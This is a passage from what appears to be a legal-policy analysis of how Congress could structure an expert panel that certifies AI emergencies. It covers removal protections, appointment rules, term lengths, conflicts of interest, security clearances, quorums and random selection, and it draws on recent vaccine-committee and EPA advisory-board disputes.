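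A later Court could extend the exception to other expert bodies or abolish it, so a designer should not rely on it. Sotomayor asked why political interference should matter only for monetary policy, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*.

Where protection from dismissal survives, courts can enforce it fairly quickly. Fifteen days after Trump's dismissal letter, a trial judge ordered that Cook stay in office, whereas it took 280 days to suspend Kennedy's vaccine appointees. Even fifteen days would be too long for an AI emergency that lasts only a weekend.

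### A task force whose members can be fired

Congress has already given some experts' findings legal force without protecting the experts from dismissal. The US Preventive Services Task Force consists of sixteen volunteers who grade services such as cancer screenings. Its grades were only advice until the Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most insurers to pay in full for anything graded A or B. Braidwood Management, a wellness company, objected that the health secretary had appointed the members on his own. It argued that people with this much power were "principal officers", whom the President must nominate and the Senate must confirm.

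In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), six U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the task force members' appointments. Kavanaugh wrote that the members were inferior officers because the secretary supervises them. The secretary can remove them at will and can block a grade before insurers have to follow it, a period of at least a year. Kavanaugh added that if the members will not withdraw a grade the secretary dislikes, the secretary can replace them and ask the new task force to rescind it.

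This is restaffing a panel to get a preferred finding, and the Court gave it as one of the reasons the task force is lawful. The Court ruled eighteen days after Kennedy dismissed the whole vaccine committee.

Under the statute, the task force is "independent" and its members should be free of political pressure "to the extent practicable". Kavanaugh held that this wording does not protect them from dismissal, because Congress must use very clear terms to limit removal. A bill that merely called an AI panel independent would likewise not protect its members from dismissal.

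### Binding findings or protected members

These rulings settle only part of the question, but they suggest that a panel's designer may have to choose between giving it legal force and protecting its members from dismissal. A certification with legal force looks like executive power, so the President can probably dismiss the people who make it. Congress may be able to protect the members of a panel that only advises, but officials can ignore its advice.

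| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| Carrying out a law against private parties is executive power | Settled in *Slaughter* |
| The President can dismiss at will the principal officers who use that power | Settled, with the Fed as the only exception so far |
| Certifying an AI emergency uses that power if the certification has legal force | Inference, probably correct |
| The President can therefore dismiss the panel's members at will | Inference, and less certain if they are inferior officers |
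| A panel that only advises uses no executive power, so Congress may protect its members | Inference, though *Slaughter* leaves room for it |
| Officials can ignore a panel that only advises | Settled, unless another law gives the advice legal effect |

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court rejected an arrangement somewhat similar to the panel. A deficit law had told the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to calculate spending cuts that the President then had to make. The Court held that this was executive work, because the Comptroller General had to interpret the law and judge the facts that determined how it applied. The ruling makes it harder to argue that certifying an emergency is not executive power because the panel gives no orders and only reports a fact, leaving the secretary to decide what to do about it.

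The fifteen-member panel has less power than that, since the secretary may ignore a "yes". But its "no" is binding, and an administration that wanted the emergency powers would attack that part of the law. *Braidwood* would help the administration, because both sides in that case agreed that the task force's members had become officers once insurers had to follow their grades.

There is less law on protecting advisers from removal. Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that a body with no executive power "need not fall within the rule" on removal, and that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions. In *Braidwood*, Kavanaugh wrote that the task force's members were "not officers at all" when their advice bound nobody. Neither opinion dealt with an advisory panel inside a government department whose members have for-cause protection. Sotomayor expects *Slaughter* to affect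 the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters but cannot fine anyone, so members of a panel that only investigates may not be protected from removal either.

The choice is easier for a designer who mainly fears a missed emergency, because the panel then mainly has to say publicly that there is an emergency, and protected advisers could do that. To prevent a false alarm, the panel needs the legal power to stop the secretary. Courts are most likely to allow protection from dismissal for members who only advise, so the protection is least useful against a secretary who wants to abuse the powers.

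### Comparing the legal forms

None of the forms below clearly combines a binding finding with members who are protected from dismissal. A panel appointed by judges might come closest, but it depends on a precedent that *Slaughter* has weakened.

| Form | Who can dismiss the members | Force of the finding | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency committee | Usually the official who appointed them, at will | Advice, unless another law gives it effect | Few obstacles, but little protection |
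| Statutory board in the executive branch | The President, at will | Can be binding | *Slaughter* probably rules out for-cause protection |
| Body serving Congress | Congress, or whomever it chooses | Advice to Congress | *Bowsher* bars it from carrying out laws |
| Panel named by judges | Unsettled: perhaps an official for cause, perhaps the President at will | Possibly binding | The members must be inferior officers |
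| Private body | Its own leaders | Advice, unless an official adopts it | Congress cannot give private people control over others |
| State body | State officials | Binding under state law only | Federal law can override it |
| Treaty body | The governments or organization that chose them | Needs a US statute to bind at home | Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, and a statute could face a constitutional challenge |

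**Agency committees and statutory boards** are the easiest forms to create and to restaff. Congress can require the secretary to wait for a committee's advice and respond to it publicly, which gives the advice more weight without making it binding. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies use their powers. But a secretary who can dismiss the committee can also arrange to get the advice they want, and then the duty to respond does not constrain them.

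The advantage of a statutory board whose members need the Senate's consent is that the President cannot choose permanent replacements alone, even though he or she can empty the board's seats in a day. This makes it harder for a President to get a false emergency certified, but no harder to prevent a real one from being certified.

**A body serving Congress** offers the best legal case for protecting members from the President, but a new majority in Congress could replace them for its own reasons.

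Making the secretary's powers depend on such a body's approval would also be risky. In 1991 the Court struck down a board of nine members of Congress because it could veto decisions about Washington's airports, so even a power only to block can be unconstitutional. Congress could act on the body's warning by passing a law, but the President could veto it, and even a willing Congress might take too long. Congress cannot avoid the veto by letting one chamber approve the emergency powers, because the Court ruled out such shortcuts in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

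It is not always clear which officials serve Congress. Trump dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who works in the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court has let her stay in office while she sues, but has not ruled on whether the dismissal was lawful, according to the Congressional Research Service.

**A panel named by judges.** The Constitution allows Congress to let courts appoint inferior officers. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court voted seven to one to uphold a law under which judges named an independent counsel to investigate senior officials. The attorney general could dismiss the counsel only for good cause.

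Before *Slaughter*, the Court had narrowed this exception to inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. Roberts did not overrule *Morrison*, but his reasoning about executive power puts it in doubt. According to Sotomayor, the government did not deny at the hearing that its argument extended to inferior officers. An AI panel would at least have limited duties, because it would answer one factual question.

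The members would also have to qualify as inferior officers, which normally means that a more senior official supervises their work. If nobody can overrule the panel, its members look more like principal officers, whom judges may not appoint. Congress might solve this by letting the secretary reject the panel's "yes" but not reverse a "no". *Braidwood* supports this idea. In it, Kavanaugh cited patent judges who were inferior officers even though they could be removed only for cause, because a superior could review their decisions, and he wrote that a superior need not be able to force subordinates to act.

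This is probably the best legal argument for a protected panel that could stop a false alarm, but no court has accepted it for such a panel. Opponents would reply that refusing to certify an emergency is itself a final decision, and that the secretary in *Braidwood* could stop any grade from taking effect.

Congress could instead have federal judges make the certification, advised by experts the judges choose. The President cannot dismiss these judges, and they already approve secret surveillance under a 1978 law. But courts decide legal disputes, and predicting what an AI model will do may not count as one. Judges would also depend heavily on their advisers, so how the advisers are chosen would still matter.

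One option is a private body. The National Academies, for example, choose their own members, and the President cannot fire them. Roberts cited Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts as organizations that Congress has chartered without giving them executive power.

Their independence does not give them influence over an official who disagrees. For example, their conclusions about greenhouse gases did not stop EPA from revoking its endangerment finding.

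Making a private body's findings binding would raise an older objection. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let part of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. But regulations often adopt technical standards written by private groups. The government first compared the health task force's grades to such standards, according to The Regulatory Review's *Expert Officers Under Political Supervision* (2025), but it dropped the argument on appeal, so the Court did not consider it in *Braidwood*. The comparison would be weaker for AI because an agency can read a standard before adopting it, while a certification would be a new decision in each emergency.

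**State panels.** The President cannot dismiss members of a state panel, though a governor might be able to. The panel could activate only that state's emergency powers, which may not cover a data center outside the state, and Congress could override the state's law. If Congress made federal emergency powers depend on a state panel, opponents would say that the President had lost control over how federal law is carried out. The Supreme Court raised a similar concern in *Printz v. United States* (1997), when it struck down a federal law that made local police chiefs run background checks on gun buyers.

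A treaty body could include experts from several countries, so no single government could replace them all. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not automatically bind American courts. Congress would have to pass a law to give the treaty body's findings force in the United States, and a company or a President could argue that the law gave foreigners control over executive power. The President might also withdraw from the treaty, ending the body's role in the United States without dismissing anyone.

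## Choosing appointers, terms and eligibility rules

A statute can set who appoints a panel's members, how long they serve and who is eligible. These rules can make it harder to replace members with people chosen for their views, even if the President can dismiss every member. They would help more on an advisory panel whose members Congress can protect from dismissal until their terms end.

### Counting the appointers

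Congress has tried both one appointer and several for the commissions that chose which US military bases to close. Under the 1988 law, the Secretary of Defense alone appointed the members. That commission completed its work, but its choice of bases drew complaints of partisanship, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*.

The *Defense Base Closure and Realignment Act of 1990* had the President nominate eight commissioners, subject to the Senate's consent. It said the President "should consult" the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader about two nominees each, and the House and Senate minority leaders about one each. The word "should" left the President free to ignore their suggestions. If the commissioners were officers of the United States, Congress could not have let its leaders appoint them, because the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v.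 Valeo* (1976) that Congress may not appoint such officers itself.

The Senate's consent was a weak check. Senator Trent Lott blocked a vote on the nominees for the 2005 round, and President George W. Bush installed all nine commissioners while the Senate was away, according to Government Executive's *Bush does end run around Congress, installs base closure panel* (2005). The Supreme Court has since narrowed the power to make such recess appointments. Bush still included at least one of the other party's choices. The White House's *Personnel Announcement* (2005) lists Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing chief whom Nancy Pelosi, then House minority leader, had recommended, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005).

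The 1990 formula is less balanced than it looks. If the President follows every suggestion and the leaders of the President's party want the same result, together they choose six of the eight commissioners when their party controls both chambers of Congress, five when it controls one, and four when it controls neither. This is the worst case, since a Speaker may disagree with a President of the same party and the President cannot fire the Speaker.

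Appointers who all work for the President offer much less protection. Suppose Congress lets the secretaries of commerce, defense and homeland security each choose five of the fifteen members. No secretary acting alone could appoint eight compliant members, but a President who wants a particular finding can tell all three whom to appoint and fire any who refuse, so in effect the panel has one appointer. For example, the three agency heads behind the January 2026 cut to the childhood vaccine schedule all served the President who had asked for the review. A designer can check for this by listing who can fire each appointer and counting appointers with the same boss as one.

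If two parties divide fifteen seats, one gets at least eight. Congress could prevent this by adding a third source of members. The President might choose five, the opposition's leaders five, and the National Academies five. Anyone who controlled one source would then need three more votes from the others. If the panel's finding binds the secretary, though, the members are probably officers under the Appointments Clause, so the leaders and academies could only suggest names.

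### How long should a list of candidates be?

A list of suggested names limits the official who appoints from it only if the list is short. The list for the UN's scientific panel on AI is as short as possible, with one name for each seat. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 members, whom the Assembly then appoints. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and three UN bodies reviewed the applications.

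The Assembly therefore had 40 names for 40 seats. It approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records. Ukraine objected to one candidate, a Russian manager at a state-owned bank, but the Assembly voted on the whole list, and Ukraine abstained. The Secretary-General largely chose the panel, although the Assembly formally appoints it.

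EPA staff normally gave managers a short list of the candidates they thought best qualified, with reasons. GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, found no such document for 20 appointments to the Science Advisory Board and CASAC in fiscal year 2018. Managers had chosen from everyone nominated. EPA said that staff had briefed the managers in depth instead and that this worked better, but it did not give the auditors the briefing documents.

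Suppose the National Academies draw up one list of candidates for all fifteen seats on the AI panel, the secretary chooses the members from it, and one in five candidates would vote as the secretary wants. With two names per seat, the list would include six such candidates, too few for a majority of eight. With three names per seat, it would include nine, which is enough. A statute should therefore keep the list to about two names per seat, though even that would fail if the academies' candidates leaned heavily one way.

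An international body can limit the influence of any one government. On the UN panel, for example, no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. But the panel only summarizes research on non-military AI and cannot certify anything, so nobody has had much reason to capture it. Despite its appointment rules, the United States complained about "the nontransparent way" its members were chosen, according to the Inquirer. A US administration that rejects a panel is unlikely to act on its warnings.

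### How long staggered terms delay a takeover

Staggered terms slow down an official who can fill only expired seats. Suppose the fifteen members serve three-year terms, with five seats expiring each year. A new secretary who appoints only compliant people will have five of them after the first turnover and ten after the second, so it takes two turnovers to reach the majority of eight. The second turnover comes between one and two years after the secretary takes office, depending on when the first one falls.

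Longer terms delay this further. The table assumes that none of the existing members is compliant.

| Term | Seats expiring | Compliant members after each turnover | Time to a majority of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, all ending together | 15 every three years | 15 | Up to 3 years |
| 3 years, staggered | 5 a year | 5, 10 | 1–2 years |
| 5 years, staggered | 3 a year | 3, 6, 9 | 2–3 years |
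| 10 years, staggered | 3 every two years | 3, 6, 9 | 4–6 years |
| Any term, with removal at will | All of them | 15 | Days |

The last row is the most important. Staggered terms protect a panel only if officials cannot dismiss its members, or choose not to. The vaccine committee's members served staggered terms, but Kennedy still replaced all of them.

The other figures are optimistic, because a secretary usually has some support on the panel already. If three of the ten members whose terms have not expired agree with the secretary, the first turnover is enough to get the preferred finding.

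Only the ten-year terms would outlast a four-year presidency. But AI changes so fast that someone who knew the most advanced models well in 2026 might know little about those of 2036. The two existing official AI panels have much shorter terms, and neither panel seems to stagger them. The UN panel's 40 members all serve from February 12, 2026 to February 11, 2029. The European Union's scientific panel, which helps enforce its AI Act, has 60 members on two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Whoever draws up the next UN list could replace the entire panel without dismissing anyone. This does little harm when a panel writes annual reports, but it would be a serious weakness if the panel certified emergencies.

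Renewable terms also give a member who hopes for a second term a reason to please the official who grants it, and they let that official speed up turnover by refusing renewals. EPA's science advisers had customarily served two consecutive three-year terms. In May 2017 the agency told nine of the 18 members of its Board of Scientific Counselors, which advises its research office, that it would not renew their terms, though they could reapply, according to EHS Daily Advisor (2017). A single, longer, nonrenewable term would remove both problems.

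A statute should also fix the date each seat expires. The base closure law came close to this by letting a replacement serve only the rest of the departed member's term. Without such a rule, an outgoing secretary could ask friendly members to resign early and then reappoint them for full terms, leaving the next government with a panel it could not change for years.

### Seats that nobody fills

Leaving seats empty, as EPA did at CASAC, can also block a certification. EPA's committee on children's health (CHPAC) lost all its members when their terms ended in February 2026. The agency had asked for nominations the previous August and promised to fill the seats by March 1. In a letter to EPA's administrator, former CHPAC members (2026) wrote that the agency had appointed no successors by September 30 and that the committee had not met for more than a year.

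EPA may not have intended this, since it had planned to use the committee for the administration's "Make America Healthy Again" program (Borst, 2026, *EPA's children's health advisory committee languishes*).

The base closure law let the President block the process in 1993 or 1995 by not sending nominations to the Senate by that year's deadline. That may be acceptable for base closures, which can wait two years.

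The EU panel's members stay in office until someone replaces them, under the European Commission's (2025) call for candidates. This keeps the seats full but gives the appointing authority a different advantage, since it can keep members it likes past their terms and replace the others whenever it chooses. Congress could limit this by letting members stay no more than, say, 90 days after their terms end, after which the academies' first choice would take the seat. If the members are officers, the academies would again lack the power to appoint them, so the law would have to give that power to a court or an official.

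### The 2017 ban on EPA grant holders

Officials can also remove members by changing who is eligible. On October 31, 2017, EPA administrator Scott Pruitt issued a directive barring current holders of EPA research grants from serving on any of the agency's 22 advisory committees. The directive exempted state, tribal and local government agencies that received grants. It also called for more members from those governments, a wider geographic spread, and regular rotation to bring in "fresh perspectives".

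Pruitt reasoned that scientists who depend on an agency's money may hesitate to criticize it. In *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017), EPA calculated that members of three committees had received more than $77 million in grants over three years while they served. According to Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020), EPA argued in a memo accompanying the directive that a grant "can create the appearance or reality of potential interference" with a member's independence.

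The worry is reasonable, but Pruitt gave no example of a grant that had influenced anyone's advice. A year earlier, the Justice Department had argued the opposite in response to an industry-allied group's lawsuit over grant holders on an air pollution panel. It said that a scientist's independence "is not impaired by the mere fact" of having won competitive research grants. *Uneven enforcement follows Pruitt edict on science panels* (Reilly, 2018) quotes this filing. Pruitt's critics also pointed out that he had set no similar limit on members with money from industry.

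On the three main boards, two scientists gave up their grants to stay and seven lost their seats, according to The Spokesman-Review. One of the seven was Robyn Wilson, a risk specialist at Ohio State University, who refused to leave an EPA-funded project and later sued.

Pruitt also replaced the three boards' chairs, all academic researchers, with people from outside universities. *EPA Bars Grant Recipients from Serving on Science Advisory Panels* (Thomas, 2017) identifies them as Tony Cox, the consultant who led CASAC during its particle review; Michael Honeycutt, a Texas state toxicologist who had often opposed stricter standards; and Paul Gilman, an executive at a waste company. Gilman had run EPA's research office under President George W. Bush, so he knew the work well.

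GAO counted the members of two of these boards just before President Trump took office and again about fourteen months later.

| Board | Academics, January 2017 | Academics, March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Science Advisory Board | 36 of 47 | 22 of 44 |
| Board of Scientific Counselors | 11 of 17 | 3 of 15 |

EPA told GAO that it had deliberately cut academics' share of seats on the Science Advisory Board to improve the balance, because they had held too many. The number of academics on the two boards fell by 22, but the grant ban directly removed at most seven people, so most of the change must have come from Pruitt's decisions about whose terms to renew and whom to appoint. The ban probably also helped him indirectly by discouraging applicants. Chris Zarba, who had run the Science Advisory Board's staff office, said in a court filing that the ban had "seriously damaged" EPA's ability to attract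 qualified scientists.

EPA did not apply the ban evenly either. Staff checked every member of the Science Advisory Board and CASAC against public grant records. Almost a year later, Reilly contacted members of twelve other committees, and those from nine knew of no effort to enforce the ban. If Pruitt was mainly worried about grants, it is hard to see why he would enforce the ban strictly on the two boards that mattered most to regulation and neglect most of the others.

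Pruitt applied the ban to sitting members at once, and by the time courts struck it down in 2020, CASAC had finished its particle review. A statute for an AI panel could prevent a repeat by limiting new eligibility rules to future appointments.

### Experts with ties to AI companies

A similar ban would restrict an AI panel much more, because so many of the best-informed experts work for AI companies or still own shares in a former employer. The UN panel allows such ties, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people who work at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Sberbank, the Russian bank that prompted Ukraine's complaint.

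**Exclusion** of people with ties to AI providers is the strictest approach. A member of the EU panel must be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with an AI provider that could affect their independence, according to the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025). An earlier draft required members to have no conflict of interest at all, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The Commission found 60 people under the narrower rule, so a panel can bar current employees and still find members.

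The draft's stricter rule might have come closer to doing that. Depending on how officials read it, "no conflict at all" could rule out anyone who owns shares in a large technology company, used to work in the industry or works in a university laboratory that takes industry money. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), argues that companies have spent so much on universities and think tanks that the EU cannot manage these conflicts. If so, many academics have conflicts too, and barring company employees does not solve the problem. The ICCL also warns that AI providers could challenge decisions in court if the panel is not impartial.

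Requiring disclosure keeps the most expertise on a panel. The UN requires members of its Scientific Panel on AI to declare their interests, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found that the panel's first report included no individual declarations. They contrast this with the European Medicines Agency, which puts members' declarations in a searchable database. They also argue that disclosure needs to be backed by a standing committee that can make members step aside.

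For a certifying panel, disclosure alone could also be dangerous for the members, because an official could use the disclosures as reasons to dismiss them. Kennedy cited conflicts of interest against a vaccine committee on which only about 5% of members reported one. On an AI panel that accepted company employees, the figure might be 40%, and the same argument would be far more persuasive. Sloppy paperwork adds to the risk, because an official looking for a pretext could blame the members for ethics officials' lapses. GAO found that EPA's ethics officials had not signed off on 17 of the 74 disclosure forms it checked.

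**Recusal**, in which a member sits out a particular case, works well when conflicts are narrow. But ACIP's rule also covered competing products, and the largest AI developers nearly all compete with one another. A similar rule would make every member with ties to any of them sit out each case.

Suppose six of the fifteen members have such ties, and certification still takes eight votes. If all six step aside, nine members remain and any two of them can block a certification. If only the two members with ties to the company under investigation step aside, thirteen remain and blocking takes six of them. But the other four members with ties may then vote on whether to shut down a competitor, which gives them a reason to support a false alarm.

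A combination seems better than any of the three alone. A statute could bar current employees of AI developers and require members to sell any shares in those companies before taking their seats. Former employees could serve but would sit out cases about their old employer for a few years. Members' declarations of interests would be public, and the law would state that an interest declared before appointment is not a ground for dismissal later. This would remove a convenient excuse for dismissing members, though it would not stop a President who can dismiss them without giving a reason. Selling shares may be difficult because some AI companies are private, and some good candidates would refuse to sell.

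The panel would still need to hear from people who know the model in question. The base closure commission had the same problem with Defense Department staff, who knew the bases but had an interest in the outcome. Congress let the commission borrow them, but they could make up no more than a third of its staff and a fifth of its professional analysts, and could not lead the analysis of any military department. Nobody in the Defense Department could write or review their performance reports for this work, which made it harder to punish them for it. An AI panel could borrow engineers from developers on similar terms and give them no vote. It should also limit staff on loan from the secretary's department.

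### Security clearances

A secretary who cannot dismiss a member may still be able to stop that member from seeing the evidence. Some of the information about a dangerous model would probably be classified, for example if it came from intelligence agencies or showed how to build a weapon, and members would need security clearances to read it. The executive branch grants clearances and can suspend them. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts have been reluctant to review such decisions since then.

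A panel member whose security clearance is suspended keeps the seat but has to leave the room when the classified briefing starts. Suppose a panel of fifteen needs eight votes to certify an emergency, and only members who have seen all the evidence may vote. Suspending eight clearances would leave seven voters and make certification impossible. An official who wants a false alarm would have to be more selective about whose clearances to suspend, because certification would still need eight votes. An official could also delay clearances for new members, which looks like ordinary bureaucracy.

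Presidents have used their power over security clearances against individual experts. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. The order also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. If an AI panel had several members from one company or university, a single order like this could remove them all.

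Congress could require the government to finish members' security clearances before they take their seats, and to report any later suspension to Congress with reasons. It could also let a member whose clearance is suspended during an emergency vote on the basis of an unclassified summary. The panel's own staff would have to write that summary, since officials outside the panel could leave out whatever they did not want the member to know. Moving clearance decisions to a different department would help only against a secretary acting alone, because that department's head also works for the President.

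## Setting voting rules, quorums and defaults

ACIP lost its quorum on March 16, 2026, when Judge Murphy suspended thirteen of its fifteen members. An AI panel could lose its quorum too, and its voting rules would then determine whether anyone could still certify an emergency.

### The committee that could not meet

By October 6 ACIP had cancelled two meetings, and Raymond thought it would probably cancel a third, planned for later that month.

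On August 5 the Food and Drug Administration approved mFlusiva, the first mRNA flu vaccine, for adults aged 50 and older. CDC would normally tell doctors who should get it, but seven weeks later it had made no recommendation (Stobbe, *CDC vaccine recommendations are at a standstill*, 2026). Without one, federal law does not require private insurers to pay for the vaccine. The medical groups that sued Kennedy point out that insurers have promised to keep covering ACIP-recommended vaccines through the end of 2027 (American Academy of Pediatrics, *Plaintiffs-Appellees' Opposition to Appellants' Motion to Expedite Appeal*, 2026). That promise protects people who want the older flu shots, but it does not clearly cover mFlusiva, because ACIP has never voted on it.

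State rules depend on the committee too. Nearly 600 state and territorial laws and regulations refer to its advice, including some that set which vaccines children need to start school. The count comes from states on the other side of the case, and the government cites it in *Defendants-Appellants' Motion to Calendar Oral Argument at the Earliest Available Date* (Woodward, Mimnaugh and Zorn, 2026).

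Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, listed other unanswered questions at a medical conference, including whether to add an early "zero dose" of measles vaccine during the current outbreak and whether people over 75 need another RSV shot. IDSA Reporter, which covered the talk, belongs to one of the societies that sued Kennedy. In early September, CDC had still said nothing about vaccines for the coming winter, according to the Washington Examiner's *Medical societies recommend vaccination for flu season while Trump CDC is silent*. *Medical groups offer vaccine guidance to fill federal vacuum* (Stein, 2026) reported that medical societies published their own advice instead.

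The standstill has also blocked Kennedy's side. Stobbe reports that officials' efforts to cut back vaccine recommendations are on hold. In an order published in June, the president told CDC and ACIP to update the childhood schedule, which Woodward and Zorn say the committee cannot do without a quorum. The changes the health department made after June 11, 2025 have no effect while the court order lasts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026*, so the earlier advice applies again.

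### Who kept the seats empty?

Woodward and Zorn blame Murphy, who they say has "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". At the October hearing Zorn added that a court might block any new appointments too. The government had told Murphy in July that if it won the appeal, Kennedy would appoint "a different ACIP, not the current ACIP".

That promise is a little odd, since the order leaves Kennedy free to appoint a different ACIP now. In the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Plaintiffs-Appellees' Response to Defendants-Appellants' Motion to Calendar Oral Argument* (2026), the medical groups argue that new members could already have voted on mFlusiva, and that Kennedy could dismiss them later if he won. They add that the government took 44 days to appeal and another 44 to ask the court to speed up the case, and never asked it to pause the order itself. CIDRAP's *Welcome!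 Everything is fine…except there is still no ACIP quorum* likewise calls the government's concern about the fall season "manufactured".

The groups have the better argument here. Kennedy did not fill the thirteen seats that Murphy emptied. The groups might sue again, but a lawsuit against a committee of recognized vaccine experts would be hard to win. They also had little reason to hurry, because they told the appeals court that relying on existing schedules was "far preferable" to letting Kennedy's committee resume work.

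With nominations open until the end of December, the committee probably won't meet before 2027 unless the appeals court restores the suspended members.

### No finding means no emergency

When ACIP cannot vote, the existing vaccine advice stays in force, which benefits the people who preferred it. The same failure on an AI panel would help an official who wants an emergency to go uncertified, because the emergency powers would stay unavailable.

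A quorum set too high makes it easier to keep a panel from voting. Suppose the fifteen-member panel still needs eight votes to certify, and Congress adds a quorum of ten. Blocking a certification by voting takes eight members, but six can prevent the meeting by staying away. A very low quorum makes a false certification easier if a majority of those present can certify. With a quorum of five, three compliant members could declare a false emergency once the secretary had dismissed or kept away ten of the others.

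It seems safer to require eight "yes" votes however many members attend, and to have no separate quorum. Forcing a false alarm then takes eight compliant members, and blocking a certification takes eight seats that are vacant or held by members who are absent or opposed. But every vacancy works as a "no" vote, so the statute also needs a way to fill seats quickly.

### Drawing members by lot

Courts choose jurors partly by lot so that neither side can pick them. Congress could do something similar with an AI panel by keeping a roster of qualified experts and drawing a few at random when a case arises. An official could still put friends on the roster but would not know which of them would hear the case.

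Suppose the roster has 60 people, as many as the European Union's scientific panel, and each case goes to nine of them. An official has managed to place 20 people on the roster who will vote as told. The number of these compliant members among the nine, *X*, follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

P(*X* = *k*) = C(20, *k*) × C(40, 9 − *k*) / C(60, 9)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. The top of the fraction counts the panels with exactly *k* compliant members, and the bottom counts all possible panels, about 14.8 billion. For *k* = 5 the formula gives 9.6%. Adding the results for *k* = 6 through 9 gives 12.6%, the chance that the official gets a majority.

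As on the fifteen-member panel, a higher threshold guards against one error at the expense of the other.

| Votes needed to certify | Compliant members who can force a false alarm | Chance of drawing that many | Compliant members who can block a true alarm | Chance of drawing that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 12.6% | 5 | 12.6% |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 3.0% | 4 | 34.2% |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 0.44% | 3 | 63.8% |

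With a threshold of seven, the official can force a false alarm in fewer than one draw in 200, but can block a true alarm in almost two draws out of three. A designer who worries equally about both errors should keep the threshold at five.

The random draw helps because the official has to corrupt many more people. Controlling a permanent panel of nine takes five appointments, but getting even a 50% chance of a majority from the roster takes 30. The randomness itself can work in the official's favor. With 20 compliant people on the roster, drawing a new panel for every case sometimes gives them a majority by luck, while a permanent panel with the same share would have three compliant members, who could never win a majority vote. With ten compliant people on the roster instead of 20, the chance of a majority falls to 0.42%.

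These figures assume that the other 40 people always vote correctly, which is optimistic. If each of them independently misses a real emergency one time in ten, and the compliant members all vote "no", a panel deciding by simple majority misses the emergency 25.5% of the time, about twice as often as in the table. Real experts read the same evidence, so their mistakes would also tend to coincide, which could raise the miss rate further.

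The model also assumes that nobody can purge the roster. If the official dismisses 20 of the other 40 people and appoints no one, the compliant members are half of those left and win a majority in 50% of draws. An official who can remove members at will could replace all 60. Random selection therefore protects against an official who picks members for a particular case but does little to stop one who remakes the whole roster.

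It also fails if the official can keep drawing panels. An official who can request five separate panels on one incident has a 49% chance that at least one will have a compliant majority. Congress could allow one draw per incident unless new evidence appears, and have a court clerk run the draw in public. Each 45-day renewal should still get a fresh panel, because under simple majority rule the chance of drawing two compliant majorities in a row is only 1.6%.

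### What happens when the panel cannot vote

Congress could let the last valid finding stand, much as the older vaccine advice now does. This would protect a true certification from an official who empties the panel to end the emergency. It would also let an official obtain a false certification, empty the panel, and keep the powers indefinitely. Limiting the carryover to one extra 45-day period would reduce that danger. The rule would not help in a new emergency, which has no earlier certification to carry over.

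An alternate panel would help with new emergencies. ACIP's charter has a version of this, which the medical groups urged Kennedy to use. When too few members can vote, a federal officer may temporarily give votes to the committee's ex officio members, who are government officials. This would be a poor substitute on an AI panel because people who work for the President would make the decision, and an official could trigger this by emptying the panel.

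The same appointers should choose the alternates and the regular members, at the same time and under the same eligibility rules, so that nobody gains much by swapping one for the other. If the panel is drawn from a roster, the alternates could be the next names drawn. They would fill gaps left by illness, recusal or a few dismissals. But if they belonged to the same department as the regular members, an order like the one that ended all memberships on Homeland Security's committees in January 2025 would remove them too.

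The remaining option is to give the secretary a limited power until enough members return. For example, the secretary might be able to order a developer to preserve its records and pause training for seven days, but not to shut down a model that hospitals use. This would help somewhat if the panel lost its members by accident. But it would reward a secretary who emptied the panel to get the power, so the statute should withhold the power if the secretary's dismissals caused the shortage. Withholding it would do little harm if the secretary emptied the panel to avoid acting, because that secretary would not have used the power anyway.

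None of these defaults forces an unwilling secretary to act. Congress could at least let the remaining members publish a warning, however few are left. A warning from two members would have no legal force, but the secretary could no longer claim that nobody had warned of an emergency.

Congress could apply the defaults in sequence. Alternates would vote first, and the limited power would take effect only if there were too few alternates. An existing certification would last at most one extra period.

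### Freezing the membership once a case is open

A freeze would limit voting to members who had held their seats for a set period, say at least 30 days, before a case began. This would stop an official from seeing what a case is about and then choosing who decides it. It would have kept Kennedy's first eight appointees from voting in June 2025, two weeks after he named them. But an official who plans ahead could still restaff the panel while nothing is pending. A freeze would not have stopped the hepatitis B vote that December, because even the September appointees had held their seats for nearly three months.

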